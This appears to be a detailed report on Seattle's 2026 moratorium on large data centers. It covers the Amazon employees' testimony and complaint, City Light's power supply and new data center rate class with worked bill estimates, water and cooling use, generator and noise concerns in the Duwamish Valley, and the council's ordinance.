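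Sutton described opposition to data centers as "very much cross-partisan". He pointed to a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters considered it urgent for the government to regulate AI, a share that is hard to reach without many Republicans. The Seattle campaign is poor evidence for his claim compared with national surveys, because its organizers and most of the coalition's signers are on the left.

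### The Amazon engineers

Three Amazon engineers, Patrick Schloesser, Darius Irani and Liesl Wigand, spoke at the June 3 committee hearings. They wanted regulation rather than a ban. Wigand argued that local governments and their communities should set the terms for construction. Schloesser wanted technology companies to offset their electricity use with renewable energy and to pay a tax on large layoffs.

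All three belong to Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, an employee group that has pressed the company on environmental issues for years. In November 2025 it published an open letter to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and his senior team, calling for renewable energy for every data center and a slower rollout of AI. Halverson reports in *Amazon employees say they were interrogated over data center comments* that more than 1,200 Amazon employees signed, along with over 4,000 people from other companies and research universities. The group also had ties to WA-AIR. One of its co-founders, Becca Deutsch, spoke on June 9 when the network launched its *People's AI Bill of Rights*, a set of demands for state legislation.

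Each engineer began by saying they were proud to live in a city that legally protects employees from retaliation. They had some reason to worry about it. Amazon fired two leaders of the employee group in 2020 after they tried to draw attention to warehouse workers' safety during the pandemic, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by Carrier Management (2026). The company said the two had violated its policies.

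In Amazon's first public response, spokesperson Margaret Callahan told Rogelberg that the company respected "our colleagues' right to voice their opinions" and had no plans to build data centers within Seattle's city limits. About a week after the testimony, Amazon's human resources staff called each engineer into a separate video meeting about a "confidential concern". Irani said the investigator asked him "the same questions over and over" and made him feel as if he had committed a crime.

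On June 18 the employee group filed a complaint with the Seattle Office for Civil Rights on behalf of the three. It relies on the city's Fair Employment Practices Ordinance, which bars employers from discriminating against workers for their political ideology. GeekWire called the law unusual. In most of the United States, a private employer can legally punish an employee for a political opinion unless some other law protects the speech.

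Amazon confirmed the investigation but gave a different reason for it. Callahan said employees may speak freely about their working environment but need approval to speak for the company. After reviewing the testimony, Amazon thought the three "may have been speaking in their capacity as Amazonians and not as private citizens".

The engineers' lawyers replied in the complaint that the engineers had testified on their own time, from public information, and "made no mention of their employer". That last claim is hard to reconcile with Schloesser's testimony as Rogelberg quotes it, in which he contrasted Amazon's spending with its layoffs and blamed the layoffs on "the leaders at my company". A listener could easily have figured out where he worked. But revealing an employer's name is different from claiming to speak for it, and probably nobody at the hearing mistook his criticism of Amazon's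 leaders for the company's official position. Amazon's argument would be stronger if one of the three engineers had given a job title as a reason to believe the testimony.

The two sides also disagree about whether Amazon threatened the engineers' jobs. According to GeekWire's account of the complaint, all three were told that the investigation could lead to termination. Bloomberg's more specific account says the investigator told each of them that it could lead to discipline, and told one that discipline could include termination. Amazon said the subject came up only because someone asked directly, and that the complaint took the answer out of context. Bloomberg's account is consistent with that explanation. Even so, an employee who asks whether she could lose her job and is told that it is possible has reason to feel threatened. Callahan told Halverson that Amazon had no plans to fire them,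 but left open whether it would take other action.

The Office for Civil Rights must decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe the allegations. If it finds for the engineers, remedies can include reinstatement, back pay and damages, but the first two would matter only if Amazon had dismissed them or cut their pay. The harder issue is whether an employer's investigation that ends without punishment can count as discrimination. If it can't, a company could question every employee who testifies without breaking the law, and some of their colleagues would probably decide not to speak. Neither the city nor Amazon appears to have announced the outcome of its investigation since June.

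## Electricity supply and household bills

Residents who opposed the data centers claimed that Seattle had no power to spare and that households would pay for the new customers through higher rates. Both claims appeared on the campaign's web page. The Burner quoted the page's description of the region's resources, including power, as "already stretched thin".

On April 22, nine members of the public addressed the City Light Review Panel, a group of customers that advises the mayor and council on the utility's plans and rates. Eight of them were worried about data centers, according to the minutes in Seattle City Light's *City Light Review Panel Meeting* (2026). Six also objected that a manager from Sabey, which was then still seeking 68 MW, sat on the panel. He holds the seat for commercial customers.

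### Where Seattle's power comes from

City Light buys close to half of the electricity it needs from the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from dams in the Columbia River basin. Staff told the panel in March that the utility's Skagit dams provide about 20 percent of current generation, according to Seattle City Light's *City Light Review Panel Meeting* (2026) for April 22. Most of the rest comes from its Boundary Dam on the Pend Oreille River.

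Bonneville's power is cheap. Seattle City Light's *2027-2032 Strategic Plan Financial Forecast* (2026) puts the 2026 cost at $174 million for 4,377 gigawatt-hours, or about $40 per megawatt-hour. A typical house uses a megawatt-hour in about seven weeks. But City Light can't buy more at that price whenever demand grows, because Bonneville sets the amount based on the utility's past demand.

City Light's supply depends on rivers, so in a drought it has to buy power on the wholesale market, often while other utilities in the region are short of water too. It pays for these purchases partly from the Rate Stabilization Account, a cash reserve meant to keep sudden costs off customers' bills. Drought and high market prices drained the account in 2023, and City Light moved $60 million into it from operating cash in two emergency transfers. Without the transfers, the balance would have fallen to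 negative $30 million.

When the reserve runs low, City Light adds a surcharge to bills. The latest surcharge, of 4 percent, ended on March 31, 2026, according to Seattle City Light's *City Light Review Panel Meeting* (2026) for June 17. Customers read about the five data centers ten days later. The state also declared a drought emergency that April. Sundberg notes that at least part of Washington had been in a declared drought in seven of the previous ten years.

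### Whether the city has power to spare

City Light still expects a surplus over the whole year. It forecasts that its wholesale sales in 2027 will exceed its purchases by $30 million, even with less water at its own dams than in about seven of every ten recent years. In July and August 2027, however, it expects its purchases to exceed its sales by about $11 million, and a customer that runs day and night would need power in those months too.

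City Light expects average demand to grow 13 percent and winter peak demand to grow 19 percent by 2035. It warns that the Northwest could face power shortages during extreme cold by 2030. Staff told the Review Panel that buying too little new power was a bigger risk than buying too much, for both reliability and cost.

Kim reported that City Light would need to nearly double its maximum generation by 2033. That is hard to reconcile with 13 percent growth in demand unless "maximum generation" means capacity, the most that power plants can produce at one moment. Wind and solar farms run at full output only some of the time, so a utility needs several megawatts of them to replace one megawatt of steady supply. City Light plans to add wind, solar, batteries and transmission that together provide an average of 276 MW by 2032.

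The growth forecast already includes some data centers, which City Light names, along with electric vehicles, as a main cause of rising demand. In December 2025, four months before the newspaper story, the utility's slides for a council committee, *We Power Seattle* (2025), listed data centers among the large customers that required transmission investment. But the forecast growth of 13 percent is only about 130 MW on average, and the five sites at full load would have added nearly three times that much.

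The city has a modest electricity surplus in most months, but City Light could not have supplied all five data centers from its existing supply, so the residents were right about the requests as a whole. New supply would also have taken years. Seattle City Light's *SCL Customer Led Workshop Presentation on the Future State* describes a goal of improving the system so that new projects start carrying power five to six years after they begin.

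### How a large customer can raise other people's bills

**New substations and lines.** City Light usually borrows for large construction projects and repays the debt over 30 years out of customers' rates. At the 5 percent interest it assumes for future bonds, each $100 million borrowed costs about $6.5 million a year. Spread over all the electricity the utility sells, that adds about 46 cents to the monthly bill of a house using 634 kilowatt-hours, City Light's example of a home without electric heat. The estimates City Light sent the developers are not public, so the total for the five sites is unknown.

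Utilities normally base rates on their average costs, known as embedded costs. In Seattle, old dams and Bonneville contracts keep that average low. A new data center paying an average-cost rate would get a share of this cheap power, and City Light would have to replace it with power that costs more than the data center pays. According to *Large Loads Interconnection Tariff Designs and State Actions* (2025), by Brattle, a consulting firm that advises utilities, average-cost pricing helps other customers only if the marginal cost, the cost of the added supply, is lower than the embedded cost.

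The staff time spent on data centers affects other customers mostly through delay, because engineers designing a 120 MW connection can't spend those hours on an apartment building. City Light's median time to connect a new customer was 54 weeks in 2024. By June 2026 it had fallen to between 36 and 46 weeks, depending on the project type, and the target for the end of the year was 26, according to Seattle City Light's *City Light Review Panel Meeting Minutes* (2026). The utility can bill for staff time on some jobs, but in June it was still clearing a backlog of those invoices.

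Regulators use the term "stranded costs" for the cost of equipment and contracts left over when a customer leaves. These include the substation and can also include the electricity, because utilities often sign power contracts for 20 years. If a data center closed after five years, City Light would have to resell the remaining power at the market price. Utilities increasingly protect themselves with upfront payments, exit fees and ramp schedules, which are agreed timetables for increasing a customer's demand. *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026) reports Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research showing a sharp increase in such tariffs since early 2025.

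### A worked example for 369 MW

If all five data centers had run at full load for a year, they would have used

369 MW × 8,760 hours = 3.23 million megawatt-hours,

or 3.2 terawatt-hours, about a third of what the city uses. They would not have run that hard in practice, but the full figure makes the arithmetic easy to follow, and the total gain or loss scales with the load.

City Light's ordinary High Demand rate applies to customers of 10 MW or more. For 2027, the utility proposed a rate of 12.04 cents per kilowatt-hour during the day from Monday to Saturday and 6.02 cents at other times, plus $5.70 a month for each kilowatt of maximum demand. At that rate, a data center with a steady load would pay about 10.2 cents per kilowatt-hour including the demand charge, or $102 per megawatt-hour. Nearly 10 percent of that would go to city and state taxes, leaving $92 to pay for the power.

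gain or loss = energy sold × (price after taxes − cost of the added power)

| Cost of added power per MWh | Where the price comes from | Yearly result for other customers | Monthly effect on a house using 634 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | Bonneville power in 2026 | $168 million gain | About $12 less |
| $99 | City Light's plan for new supply | $23 million loss | About $1.60 more |
| $150 | Invented price for a bad drought year | $188 million loss | About $13 more |

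The table assumes that the data centers pay separately for all their grid equipment and cause no other costs, and that City Light spreads the gain or loss evenly over every other kilowatt-hour it sells. The $99 is the $239 million that City Light expects to pay for new supply in 2032, divided by the energy that an average of 276 MW produces in a year. It is a long-term planning cost and includes batteries and transmission, so it can differ a lot from the market price on a given day.

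The $40 price wouldn't be available for a new customer, because Bonneville wouldn't sell City Light that much more power at that price. The $99 row is more realistic, though probably too low. City Light plans to buy the first 276 MW for growth it already expects, and it would have to find even more for the data centers in a region where other utilities are also buying. To break even at $99, City Light would have to charge about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, only 8 percent above the ordinary rate. The $150 row shows what could happen if the utility connected the data centers before securing a supply for them.

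City Light expects average rates to rise by about 9.5 percent a year. If the High Demand rate rose as fast, it would reach about 16 cents by 2032. At that price and a power cost of $99, the same data centers would produce a gain of nearly $150 million a year, which would help pay for new cables and dam repairs that the city needs anyway. Households would therefore face the most risk in the early years and whenever power cost much more than City Light had planned.

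The city government would gain money in every row of the table. Its 6 percent tax on Seattle City Light's revenue would bring in about $20 million a year from the five sites, even if the utility's other customers were losing money on them.

### The terms City Light wrote

In April, City Light changed, or at least settled, its plan for supplying the data centers. Andy Strong had at first expected the policy to require them to find their own generation. By April 28, slides for the mayor's executive team described an arrangement in which City Light would find the power and transmission and the customer would pay all the costs for the term of an agreement. The utility does not appear to have explained the change publicly.

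A data center that finds its own power may choose to burn gas, while a utility that buys power for a data center is still responsible for the contracts if that customer goes bankrupt. City Light's approach lets it control the source of the power, which matters because Washington State aims to have fully renewable and non-emitting electricity by 2045.

By April 22, less than a week after the letter campaign began, the mayor's office had cleared the policy to move forward, so the emails probably had little influence on its main terms. Staff told the Review Panel that new large customers should not benefit from decades of investment in hydropower and infrastructure, because "it's not fair and it's not right."

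Seattle City Light says the adopted policy covers data centers that request 10 MVA or more of new or expanded service. These data centers pay a higher rate than other customers to reflect the cost of the additional power, and sign an agreement to pay for infrastructure and related costs. They also wait in a queue until City Light has the power and equipment to serve them, and must cut their use when demand peaks. The queue is the best protection against the outcome in the $150 row, because City Light doesn't have to buy power for a new data center when the market is already short.

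The agreement makes the customer responsible "for the life of the contract", so that responsibility could end before City Light's own commitments do. For example, a ten-year service agreement would not cover the second half of a 20-year power purchase unless the customer also owed an exit fee. City Light's published description gives neither a contract length nor a price per kilowatt-hour, so it is hard to judge how well the policy protects against this.

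Existing data centers keep their ordinary rates unless they expand by enough to reach the threshold. City Light's example of a High Demand data center pays about $984,000 a month in 2026, which implies an average load of about 14 MW. A new data center of that size would pay the higher rate. The policy also excludes other industries, although City Light's strategic plan had described separate rates for new large commercial and industrial uses in general. A new steel mill could need as much expensive power as a data center and still pay the average-cost rate.

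Other utilities in the region have taken similar steps. Tacoma Public Utilities' *Resolution No. U-11413* created a class for customers using an average of 10 MW or more, effective January 2024. In Grant County, which includes Quincy, the first goal of Grant PUD's *2026 Rates Package* (2025) was to protect "core customers from the cost of load growth" beyond what the dams of its Priest Rapids project supply. Seattle had the advantage of writing its rules before any data center of this size had connected.

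### The July deadline and the new rates

Under the City of Seattle's work plan for the moratorium, City Light was to send the council its analysis and a proposal on electricity by July 1. City Light does not appear to have published a separate report. It had already presented its 2027–2028 rate ordinance, which included the data center class, to a council committee on June 17. According to the minutes of that morning's Review Panel meeting, City Light was also explaining the policy and its possible effect on rates to the companies that had inquired.

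The council approved the utility's strategic plan on July 7, according to Seattle City Light (2026). It seems to have voted on rates two weeks later, because KIRO 7's *Council approves 9.5% Seattle City Light rate hikes* (2026) appeared on July 22, and City Light had told its panel to expect a final vote late that month. The data center policy took effect immediately.

For everyone else, the ordinance raises rates by an average of 9.5 percent in 2027 and again in 2028. The monthly bill for the example house without electric heat rises from $97 to $107 and then to $116. Axios' *Seattle-area electricity rates are set to soar* (2026) reports projected annual increases of 7 to 11 percent from 2029 through 2032. The ordinance also makes about 31,000 more customers eligible for a 60 percent discount and enlarges the reserve that the 2023 drought emptied.

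The five proposed data centers did not cause these increases, since none of the companies had applied for service. Staff told the Review Panel that the biggest change from earlier years was in operating costs, especially labor. Some recent union agreements had raised pay by 20 to 35 percent to match market rates. Seattle City Light also cites a nearly 39 percent rise in the price of electrical parts and materials between 2020 and 2025, along with aging cables and growing demand. Data centers are part of that expected growth, so they contribute somewhat to the increases, but households would still be paying about $10 more a month in 2027 even if all four companies had dropped their plans in April.

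Some households face a steeper rise for a reason unrelated to data centers. City Light is raising its fixed monthly charge from $12 to $16.78 in 2027 and $23.55 in 2028. The bill for an apartment that uses little electricity will rise about 16 percent in 2027, while bills for High Demand customers will rise 9.1 percent on average. When a panel member asked why the largest customers had the smaller increase, staff attributed it to changes in when those customers use power. That explanation is reasonable, but the difference is awkward for City Light, which is trying to persuade residents that they don't subsidize big business.

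### The argument that data centers can lower rates

The industry's reply begins with the way a utility calculates its average rate:

average rate = revenue the utility needs ÷ electricity it sells

In 2027, City Light needs $1,319 million from sales of 8,998 gigawatt-hours, an average of 14.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Much of that money pays for dams, wires and debt, which cost the same however much power customers use. If a new customer adds more revenue than cost, other customers' share of these fixed costs falls.

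Some evidence from elsewhere supports this. A memo from CloudHQ, a data center developer, cites an estimate by the California utility PG&E that each additional 1,000 MW of data center demand could save its customers 1 to 2 percent on monthly bills. The memo also cites Texas, where total transmission costs rose between 2015 and 2024 while the cost per megawatt-hour, after inflation, was flat or falling. CloudHQ has an interest in the conclusion, and so does PG&E, which would gain customers. The Texas figures record actual costs, but they cover only transmission and reflect all kinds of growth in demand, so they can't show how data centers affected household bills.

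PG&E is also a poor guide to Seattle. Its rates are among the highest in the country, so a new customer is more likely to pay more than it costs to serve. City Light's average cost of purchased power in 2027, net of surplus sales, is about $28 per megawatt-hour its customers use. New supply, at $99, costs more than three times as much, so City Light has more to lose than PG&E by charging new customers an average price.

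Savings also don't reach households automatically. In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* (2026), the consultant Edward Burgess agrees that rates should fall when sales grow faster than costs, but he argues that some utilities combine old, lower sales figures with updated costs, which locks in higher rates. City Light has less reason to do this because it has no shareholders, and it sets rates every two years from a forecast of sales. Any extra revenue could go into its reserves or reduce a later rate increase.

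Portland General Electric asked Oregon regulators in June 2026 to raise rates for data centers by 29 percent and lower them for homes and small businesses, according to Willamette Week's *PGE Seeks Increased Electricity Rates for Data Centers* (2026). The utility probably would not have proposed this if it thought data centers were already covering their costs. The request supports the residents' worry about ordinary rates, and it also suggests that a regulator or city council can correct the problem through pricing.

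The Seattle Times opinion article *Seattle's data center moratorium* accepts the concerns as legitimate but criticizes the council, arguing that the city could have charged data centers their full cost of service without halting applications. On electricity bills alone, the argument is persuasive. The rate class sets what data centers pay and applies in Tukwila, whereas the moratorium doesn't set rates or apply there. The moratorium did remove the risk that a large project would get a building permit before the new rates were in place, but that risk was small because City Light adopted the rates six weeks later and no company had applied for service.

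The industry could still object to the rate class itself. In the Washington State Department of Revenue's *Data Center Industry Energy Subgroup Preliminary Findings* (2025), an industry group advising the state warned against policies that "overcorrect for risks to other ratepayers" and argued that utilities should not ordinarily single out one industry for different rates. City Light can answer that new data centers cost more to serve than existing customers, but that answer is weaker because the steel mill would pay an average-cost rate. A class covering every new load above 10 MVA would be easier to defend.

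The residents' claim about bills was well founded in April, when the ordinary High Demand rate was the only one for a customer of this size. Since July, a new data center in City Light's territory should raise household bills only if its contract ends too early or the utility underestimates the cost of power. Data centers elsewhere in the Northwest can still raise bills because City Light has to buy power from a shared wholesale market in a dry August. The utility expects the region's electricity demand to grow 30 percent over the next decade.

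## Water, pollution and land near the sites

The coalition letter that Food & Water Watch posted in May asked the council to protect "power, water, and quality of life". Council member Debora Juarez raised similar concerns on May 20 about water use, the loss of industrial land, and pollution from noise, light and exhaust, Sundberg reported. None of the companies had published a building design, so outsiders didn't know how they would cool the servers, how many generators they would install or how close the buildings would be to homes. Almost all the evidence comes from data centers elsewhere, and not all of it applies equally well to Seattle.

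### How cooling uses water

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of cooling. First, air or a liquid carries heat from the servers to a heat exchanger. A liquid system at this stage recirculates the same fluid in a closed loop and consumes almost no water. Second, the building releases the heat outdoors. A cooling tower does this by evaporating some of its water, which the operator has to keep replacing. A dry cooler blows outside air over pipes, like a car radiator, and uses no water but more electricity. Some data centers run dry for most of the year and evaporate water only on the hottest days.

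The phrase "closed-loop cooling" can mislead because it may describe only the first stage of cooling. Han and colleagues cite a data center under construction whose closed loop "recirculates the same water", but its operator has secured 8 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling in peak heat. If a developer promised Seattle a closed loop, the city would still need to ask how the heat leaves the building.

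Large technology companies report that water-cooled data centers can use 25 to 35 percent less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. The difference can be smaller over a full year. In Nevada, one company's mostly dry data center used 6.4 to 10.2 percent more total energy per unit of computing than its evaporative one. At those rates, a site averaging 80 MW with evaporative cooling would average about 85 to 88 MW with dry cooling. Much of the extra demand would come in July and August, when City Light already expects to buy more power than it sells.

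### What an 80 MW site would need

The industry measures water use in liters consumed per kilowatt-hour that the computing equipment uses. The 2024 figures for the 12 large companies that Han and colleagues examined ranged from 0.06 to 1.36. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief from the water research organization Pacific Institute, cites an average of 0.36 for all US data centers and about 1.8 for those built for AI.

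Much of this range depends on how much of its heat a site removes by evaporation. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site that removed all its heat this way would need about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. The national average implies that about a quarter of the heat leaves by evaporation. A site could use 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour if its cooling equipment added heat of its own and it evaporated water nearly all year, which would be surprising in Seattle's mild climate.

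The three requests still open in late May averaged 83 MW. If 80 MW of computing equipment ran all day, it would use 1.92 million kilowatt-hours, and its water use would be

gallons per day = 1,920,000 × liters per kilowatt-hour ÷ 3.785.

| Liters per kWh | What the figure describes | Gallons consumed per day | Share of Seattle's reliable supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Lowest of the 12 companies | 30,000 | 0.02% |
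| 0.36 | Average US data center, 2023 | 183,000 | 0.11% |
| 0.65 | Seven co-location companies, 2024 | 330,000 | 0.19% |
| 1.36 | Highest of the 12 companies | 690,000 | 0.40% |
| 1.8 | AI data centers | 913,000 | 0.53% |

The 0.65 row is probably the best starting point, because Equinix runs co-location data centers. The figures in all the rows are somewhat high, since part of a site's 80 MW would go to cooling and the servers would rarely all run at full load. The site would have to withdraw about a third more water than it consumed, because roughly a quarter of the water withdrawn would go down the sewer. In the last row, the withdrawal would be 1.2 million gallons a day.

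The final column uses 172 million gallons a day, the amount that Seattle Public Utilities (SPU), the city's water department, says it can reliably supply (its "firm yield"). SPU's *Long-Range Water Demand Forecast* projects that demand will reach only 137 million gallons a day by 2039. The forecast comes from a 2019 plan and predates the five requests, but the region has been good at saving water. It uses about as much as it did in the 1950s, with more than twice the population, according to the Saving Water Partnership's *2025 Annual Report*.

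At the AI rate and full load, the five sites together would have withdrawn about 5.6 million gallons of water a day, or 3 percent of the reliable supply. They would have used electricity equal to a third of the city's average use. Residents therefore had much less reason to fear a general water shortage than a strained power supply.

The hottest days are a more serious concern. Cooley and Shimabuku report that a data center's peak daily water use can be 3 to 30 times its average, while a hospital's is usually less than 3 times. Han and colleagues estimate that 100 MW of computing with evaporative cooling needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day of peak water capacity outside hot climates. At the same rate, 80 MW would need 0.4 to 2 million. Seattle's hottest days come in its dry season, when the area gets less rain than Tucson. In 2025 the reservoirs were full in May but had fallen to about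 84 percent of their normal level by early August, according to Seattle Public Utilities' *Water Supply Update* (2025). The utility still expected enough water for people and fish that summer.

Local pipes could be a tighter limit than the reservoirs. Han and colleagues found that some projects with a peak demand of only about 0.1 million gallons a day needed major upgrades to local water systems. According to Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026), city water systems supply 97 percent of data centers' water, and households can end up paying for such upgrades. It is not public whether the water mains in SoDo could serve a large data center, or what it would cost to enlarge them.

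SPU was supposed to address these costs by October 30, 2026. The City of Seattle's work plan required it to send the council an analysis of data centers' water use, with proposed rates, and to consider non-potable water for cooling. SPU does not appear to have published the analysis by early December, although it may have sent the council a copy. Non-potable cooling is a realistic option, because Cooley and Shimabuku found that 24 percent of the water withdrawn by 65 large data centers came from sources such as recycled water and seawater.

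Any new rate also might not apply to the Tukwila project. Tukwila belongs to the Cascade Water Alliance (2025), a group of local water systems that receives 33.3 million gallons a day from SPU. A data center there could draw on the same rivers as one in SoDo, but it would be Tukwila's customer, so SPU probably couldn't set its water rate, although City Light can set the price of electricity in both places.

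### The Dalles and Hillsboro

The Dalles, a city of about 16,200 people on the Columbia River in Oregon, has unusually good records of Google's water use. Google used 104 million gallons there in 2012 and 434 million in 2024, according to Ehrlich (2026), in *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate*, which draws on city records that the public broadcaster OPB requested. The 2024 figure was a third of the city's water, and the population had grown by 12 percent since 2012. In 2025, Google used nearly 550 million gallons, almost 40 percent of the total, according to OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google’s data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026).

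The Dalles now wants 150 acres of the Mount Hood National Forest so that it can triple the size of its reservoir. Environmental groups worry that the city will take too much water from the Dog River, a refuge for threatened fish. Google was probably at least one factor in the plan, although Mayor Richard Mays said in OPB's *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026) that "Google is really not a factor in this at all." The city has had plans for a larger reservoir since 1991, which supports him. But in 2020 its staff told federal regulators that the existing reservoir would be enough for at least another ten years. The next year they presented Google-funded studies showing that the city needed more water infrastructure to meet future demand, including from two new data center buildings.

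Google also agreed in 2021 to transfer about $28.5 million in water infrastructure to The Dalles. The company says an underground storage system and the groundwater rights it gave the city provide more than 100 million additional gallons a year. That is about a quarter of what its data centers used in 2024.

Seattle's water system is far larger than The Dalles's. It draws from the Cedar and South Fork Tolt rivers and serves 1.6 million people, according to Seattle Public Utilities' *Drinking Water Quality Report 2025*. Google's 2025 use in The Dalles, about 1.5 million gallons a day, would be less than 1 percent of Seattle's reliable supply. The growth in that one customer's demand is a more useful warning for Seattle. Google's use quadrupled in 12 years, so a city that looked only at the first year would have badly underestimated later demand.

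In Hillsboro, near Portland, by contrast, about 14 data center sites used 111 million gallons in 2025, or 1.76 percent of the city's water, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Data Center Water Use in Hillsboro* (2026). Most of the sites have closed-loop systems. The average site used about 22,000 gallons a day, not much more than the 18,000 that Cooley and Shimabuku give for a large office building.

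Cooley and Shimabuku found that 91 percent of the 65 data centers they studied withdrew more water than a large office building, and the typical one withdrew nearly seven times as much. Industry representatives often say that most data centers use no more than such a building. The Hillsboro figures suggest this comparison can be roughly right where operators choose the right cooling, though the city doesn't report the size of its sites. Seattle could ask for similar designs if it were willing to supply the extra electricity they need.

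### Noise, generators and heat

**Noise.** Council member Eddie Lin named noise among the harms of large data centers when the bill passed. The ordinance states that they can produce "a significant amount of noise and heat" that harms nearby residents, but it gives no measurements. Cooling fans run day and night, and ten identical fans are about 10 decibels louder than one. Over open ground, the sound drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so it would be about 12 decibels quieter at a house 400 meters away than at one 100 meters away. A reading from a data center in another state is therefore a poor guide to noise in SoDo unless the equipment and distances are similar.

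Dry coolers generally need to move more air than cooling towers, so a design that saves water may be noisier. Seattle's noise code limits the sound that crosses from one property to another. The limits are stricter at night in residential areas, so a steady hum would be most likely to break them then.

Many Oregon data centers rely on diesel generators for backup power, and OPB (2026) reports that these could release massive amounts of pollution into nearby communities if they ran. Diesel exhaust contains fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which make asthma worse. The generators usually run only for regular tests, but a power failure could start all of a site's generators at once. A large site needs many of them. For example, 80 MW would take 32 generators at 2.5 MW each.

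Generators this large would normally need approval from the Puget Sound Clean Air Agency, the regional air regulator. The permit conditions matter more under City Light's new policy, because an operator told to cut its grid use at peak demand could run its diesel generators instead unless the permit forbade it. Running them would reduce the load on the grid but expose neighbors to the exhaust.

**Heat.** A data center drawing 80 MW gives off about 80 MW of heat, as much as 53,000 portable heaters of 1.5 kilowatts each. Lin said in April that South Seattle already suffers from heat islands, areas that pavement and buildings make hotter than their surroundings. Dry cooling releases the heat as hot air, while evaporative cooling carries much of it away in water vapor and warms the air near the building less. How much a data center would warm a Seattle street is unclear because it depends on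 the wind, the height of the exhaust and the building's design. The city had no specific heat standard for data centers, but its work plan calls for considering one.

### The south end and the Duwamish Valley

The Duwamish River runs between SoDo and Tukwila, the two areas still under consideration in late May, through Seattle's main industrial district and past the neighborhoods of Georgetown and South Park. A century of industry polluted the riverbed so badly that in 2001 the federal government added the lower river to the Superfund list, its register of the country's most contaminated sites.

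Rebecca Young told council members on May 20 that South Seattle and Tukwila had "historically borne the brunt of industrial development and pollution". She said they should not become "sacrifice zones", a term for places that bear pollution so that people elsewhere can benefit. She asked for a full evaluation of the possible harms and benefits before any expansion. The city had not yet done one, which strengthened her complaint.

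South Seattle Emerald's *What AI Data Centers Could Mean for South Seattle Communities* (2026) says that the south end is more polluted than richer parts of Seattle and has more childhood asthma as a result. Audrey Wang Gosselin, the electrical engineer who testified at the same hearing, wrote the article and discloses that she sits on 350 Seattle's board. She gives no asthma rates, and housing and income also affect the disease. Whatever the cause, the same amount of diesel exhaust would do more harm in a neighborhood where more children already have asthma.

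Jenn Strang, a spokesperson for City Light, told the Emerald that the developers had chosen the locations and that the utility "had no say in where". That means City Light didn't steer the projects to the south end, but it doesn't address the complaint. The south end could still end up with most of the data centers without anyone intending it, because developers look for large industrial lots, and Seattle's zoning and history put many of those lots along the Duwamish.

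The valley's pollution is well established, which gives the city a reason to set stricter requirements for a data center in SoDo than for an identical one in a cleaner area. Nobody has shown, however, that the five data centers would have made the air there measurably worse. In a May statement, the City of Seattle (2026) said it would press for state rules on air and noise pollution, sustainable water use and job quality.

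### Industrial land, jobs and taxes

Neil Patel of the Georgetown Business Association, a longtime technology worker, told the council that data centers "do not actually create jobs". He said a well-designed one needs so little attention that a visiting team or remote staff can maintain it. His claim is too strong as stated, because large data centers employ technicians and guards. His better point was that a lot used for a data center can't also hold a factory or a repair shop, which would probably employ more people.

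How much Seattle would lose depends on what the data center replaces. Prologis's yard space and old buildings, for example, may support few jobs today. The city also has little experience with data centers outside downtown, where all of its existing, smaller ones are located, according to the ordinance. Seattle's land use code didn't define data centers until the moratorium added a definition, so its industrial zoning had no rules written specifically for them.

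Supporters of data centers point to construction work and tax revenue. Building a data center can employ electricians, pipefitters and other trades for a year or more, but most of those jobs end when it opens, a pattern Juarez called "boom and bust". Neither the developers nor the city appears to have published an estimate of construction or permanent jobs for the five sites, so both Patel's claim and the industry's are hard to test.

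The Data Center Coalition's figure of $1.8 billion in taxes for 2023 covers all of Washington and may include taxes paid by suppliers and workers as well as data centers. The state has also given up some revenue. *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026) cites a finding by the environmental justice group Front and Centered that data centers reported almost $200 million in tax breaks in 2025. If both figures are right, the industry still brought in far more tax revenue than it was excused from paying.

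The legislature ended one of those breaks earlier in 2026, saving about $50 million a year. Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to end what he calls essentially the last one, which would save another $25 million. Together, these savings are well under half of the $200 million, and Ferguson's office did not answer Sundberg's question about the difference.

For Seattle, the most predictable revenue is the 6 percent tax on City Light's income. An 80 MW site at full load would add about $4 million a year in tax at the ordinary High Demand rate. Sales tax on servers, which operators replace every few years, could add more. This money would help pay for services across the city, so Georgetown and South Park would get only a share unless the city set some aside for the neighborhoods next to the sites.

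## What the council adopted in response

On June 9, 2026, the council passed Ordinance 127447, which stops permit applications for large data centers for a year, and Resolution 32204, which asks city departments to study their effects. The campaign got the pause it had asked for but not the permanent ban that its form also requested, and the final text lets existing data centers grow.

### What moved the officials

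Council members Eddie Lin and Alexis Mercedes Rinck responded first, at about the time the letter campaign started, and Mayor Katie Wilson followed on April 17. In *Statement on data centers*, Wilson (2026) said she shared residents' concerns about environmental justice, the economy and electricity costs. In The Guardian's *Seattle, home to Amazon and Microsoft, poised to pass moratorium*, she said that she and many council members were happy to pursue a moratorium, "especially knowing that there was really strong public support".

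Lin told KIRO 7 that news of the companies' inquiries had spurred him to act, which gave him a reason to start before most of the emails arrived. When he announced the bill on April 30, he also cited the thousands of Seattleites who had "made their voices heard". The Guardian reported that his office had received more than 10,000 emails for the moratorium by early June. That is about a tenth of the campaign's total, which supports the lower estimate that roughly 10,000 people wrote.

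Council member Debora Juarez had been working on data centers since about January, and told KIRO 7 after the vote that she had started on a bill before the news broke. No draft from that period appears to be public, so it is unclear how much of her early work is in the final measures. One of her concerns was tribal water rights. Juarez, an enrolled member of the Blackfeet Nation, told The Guardian that tribes had been among the first to organize against data centers and that the city had consulted tribal lawyers about regulation.

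Her public position hardened during the spring. At the council's first discussion she guessed that her colleagues would not want businesses to think they were "not interested in AI", Sundberg reported. On June 9 she said she would halt AI and data center development entirely if she could, and the audience cheered, according to GeekWire.

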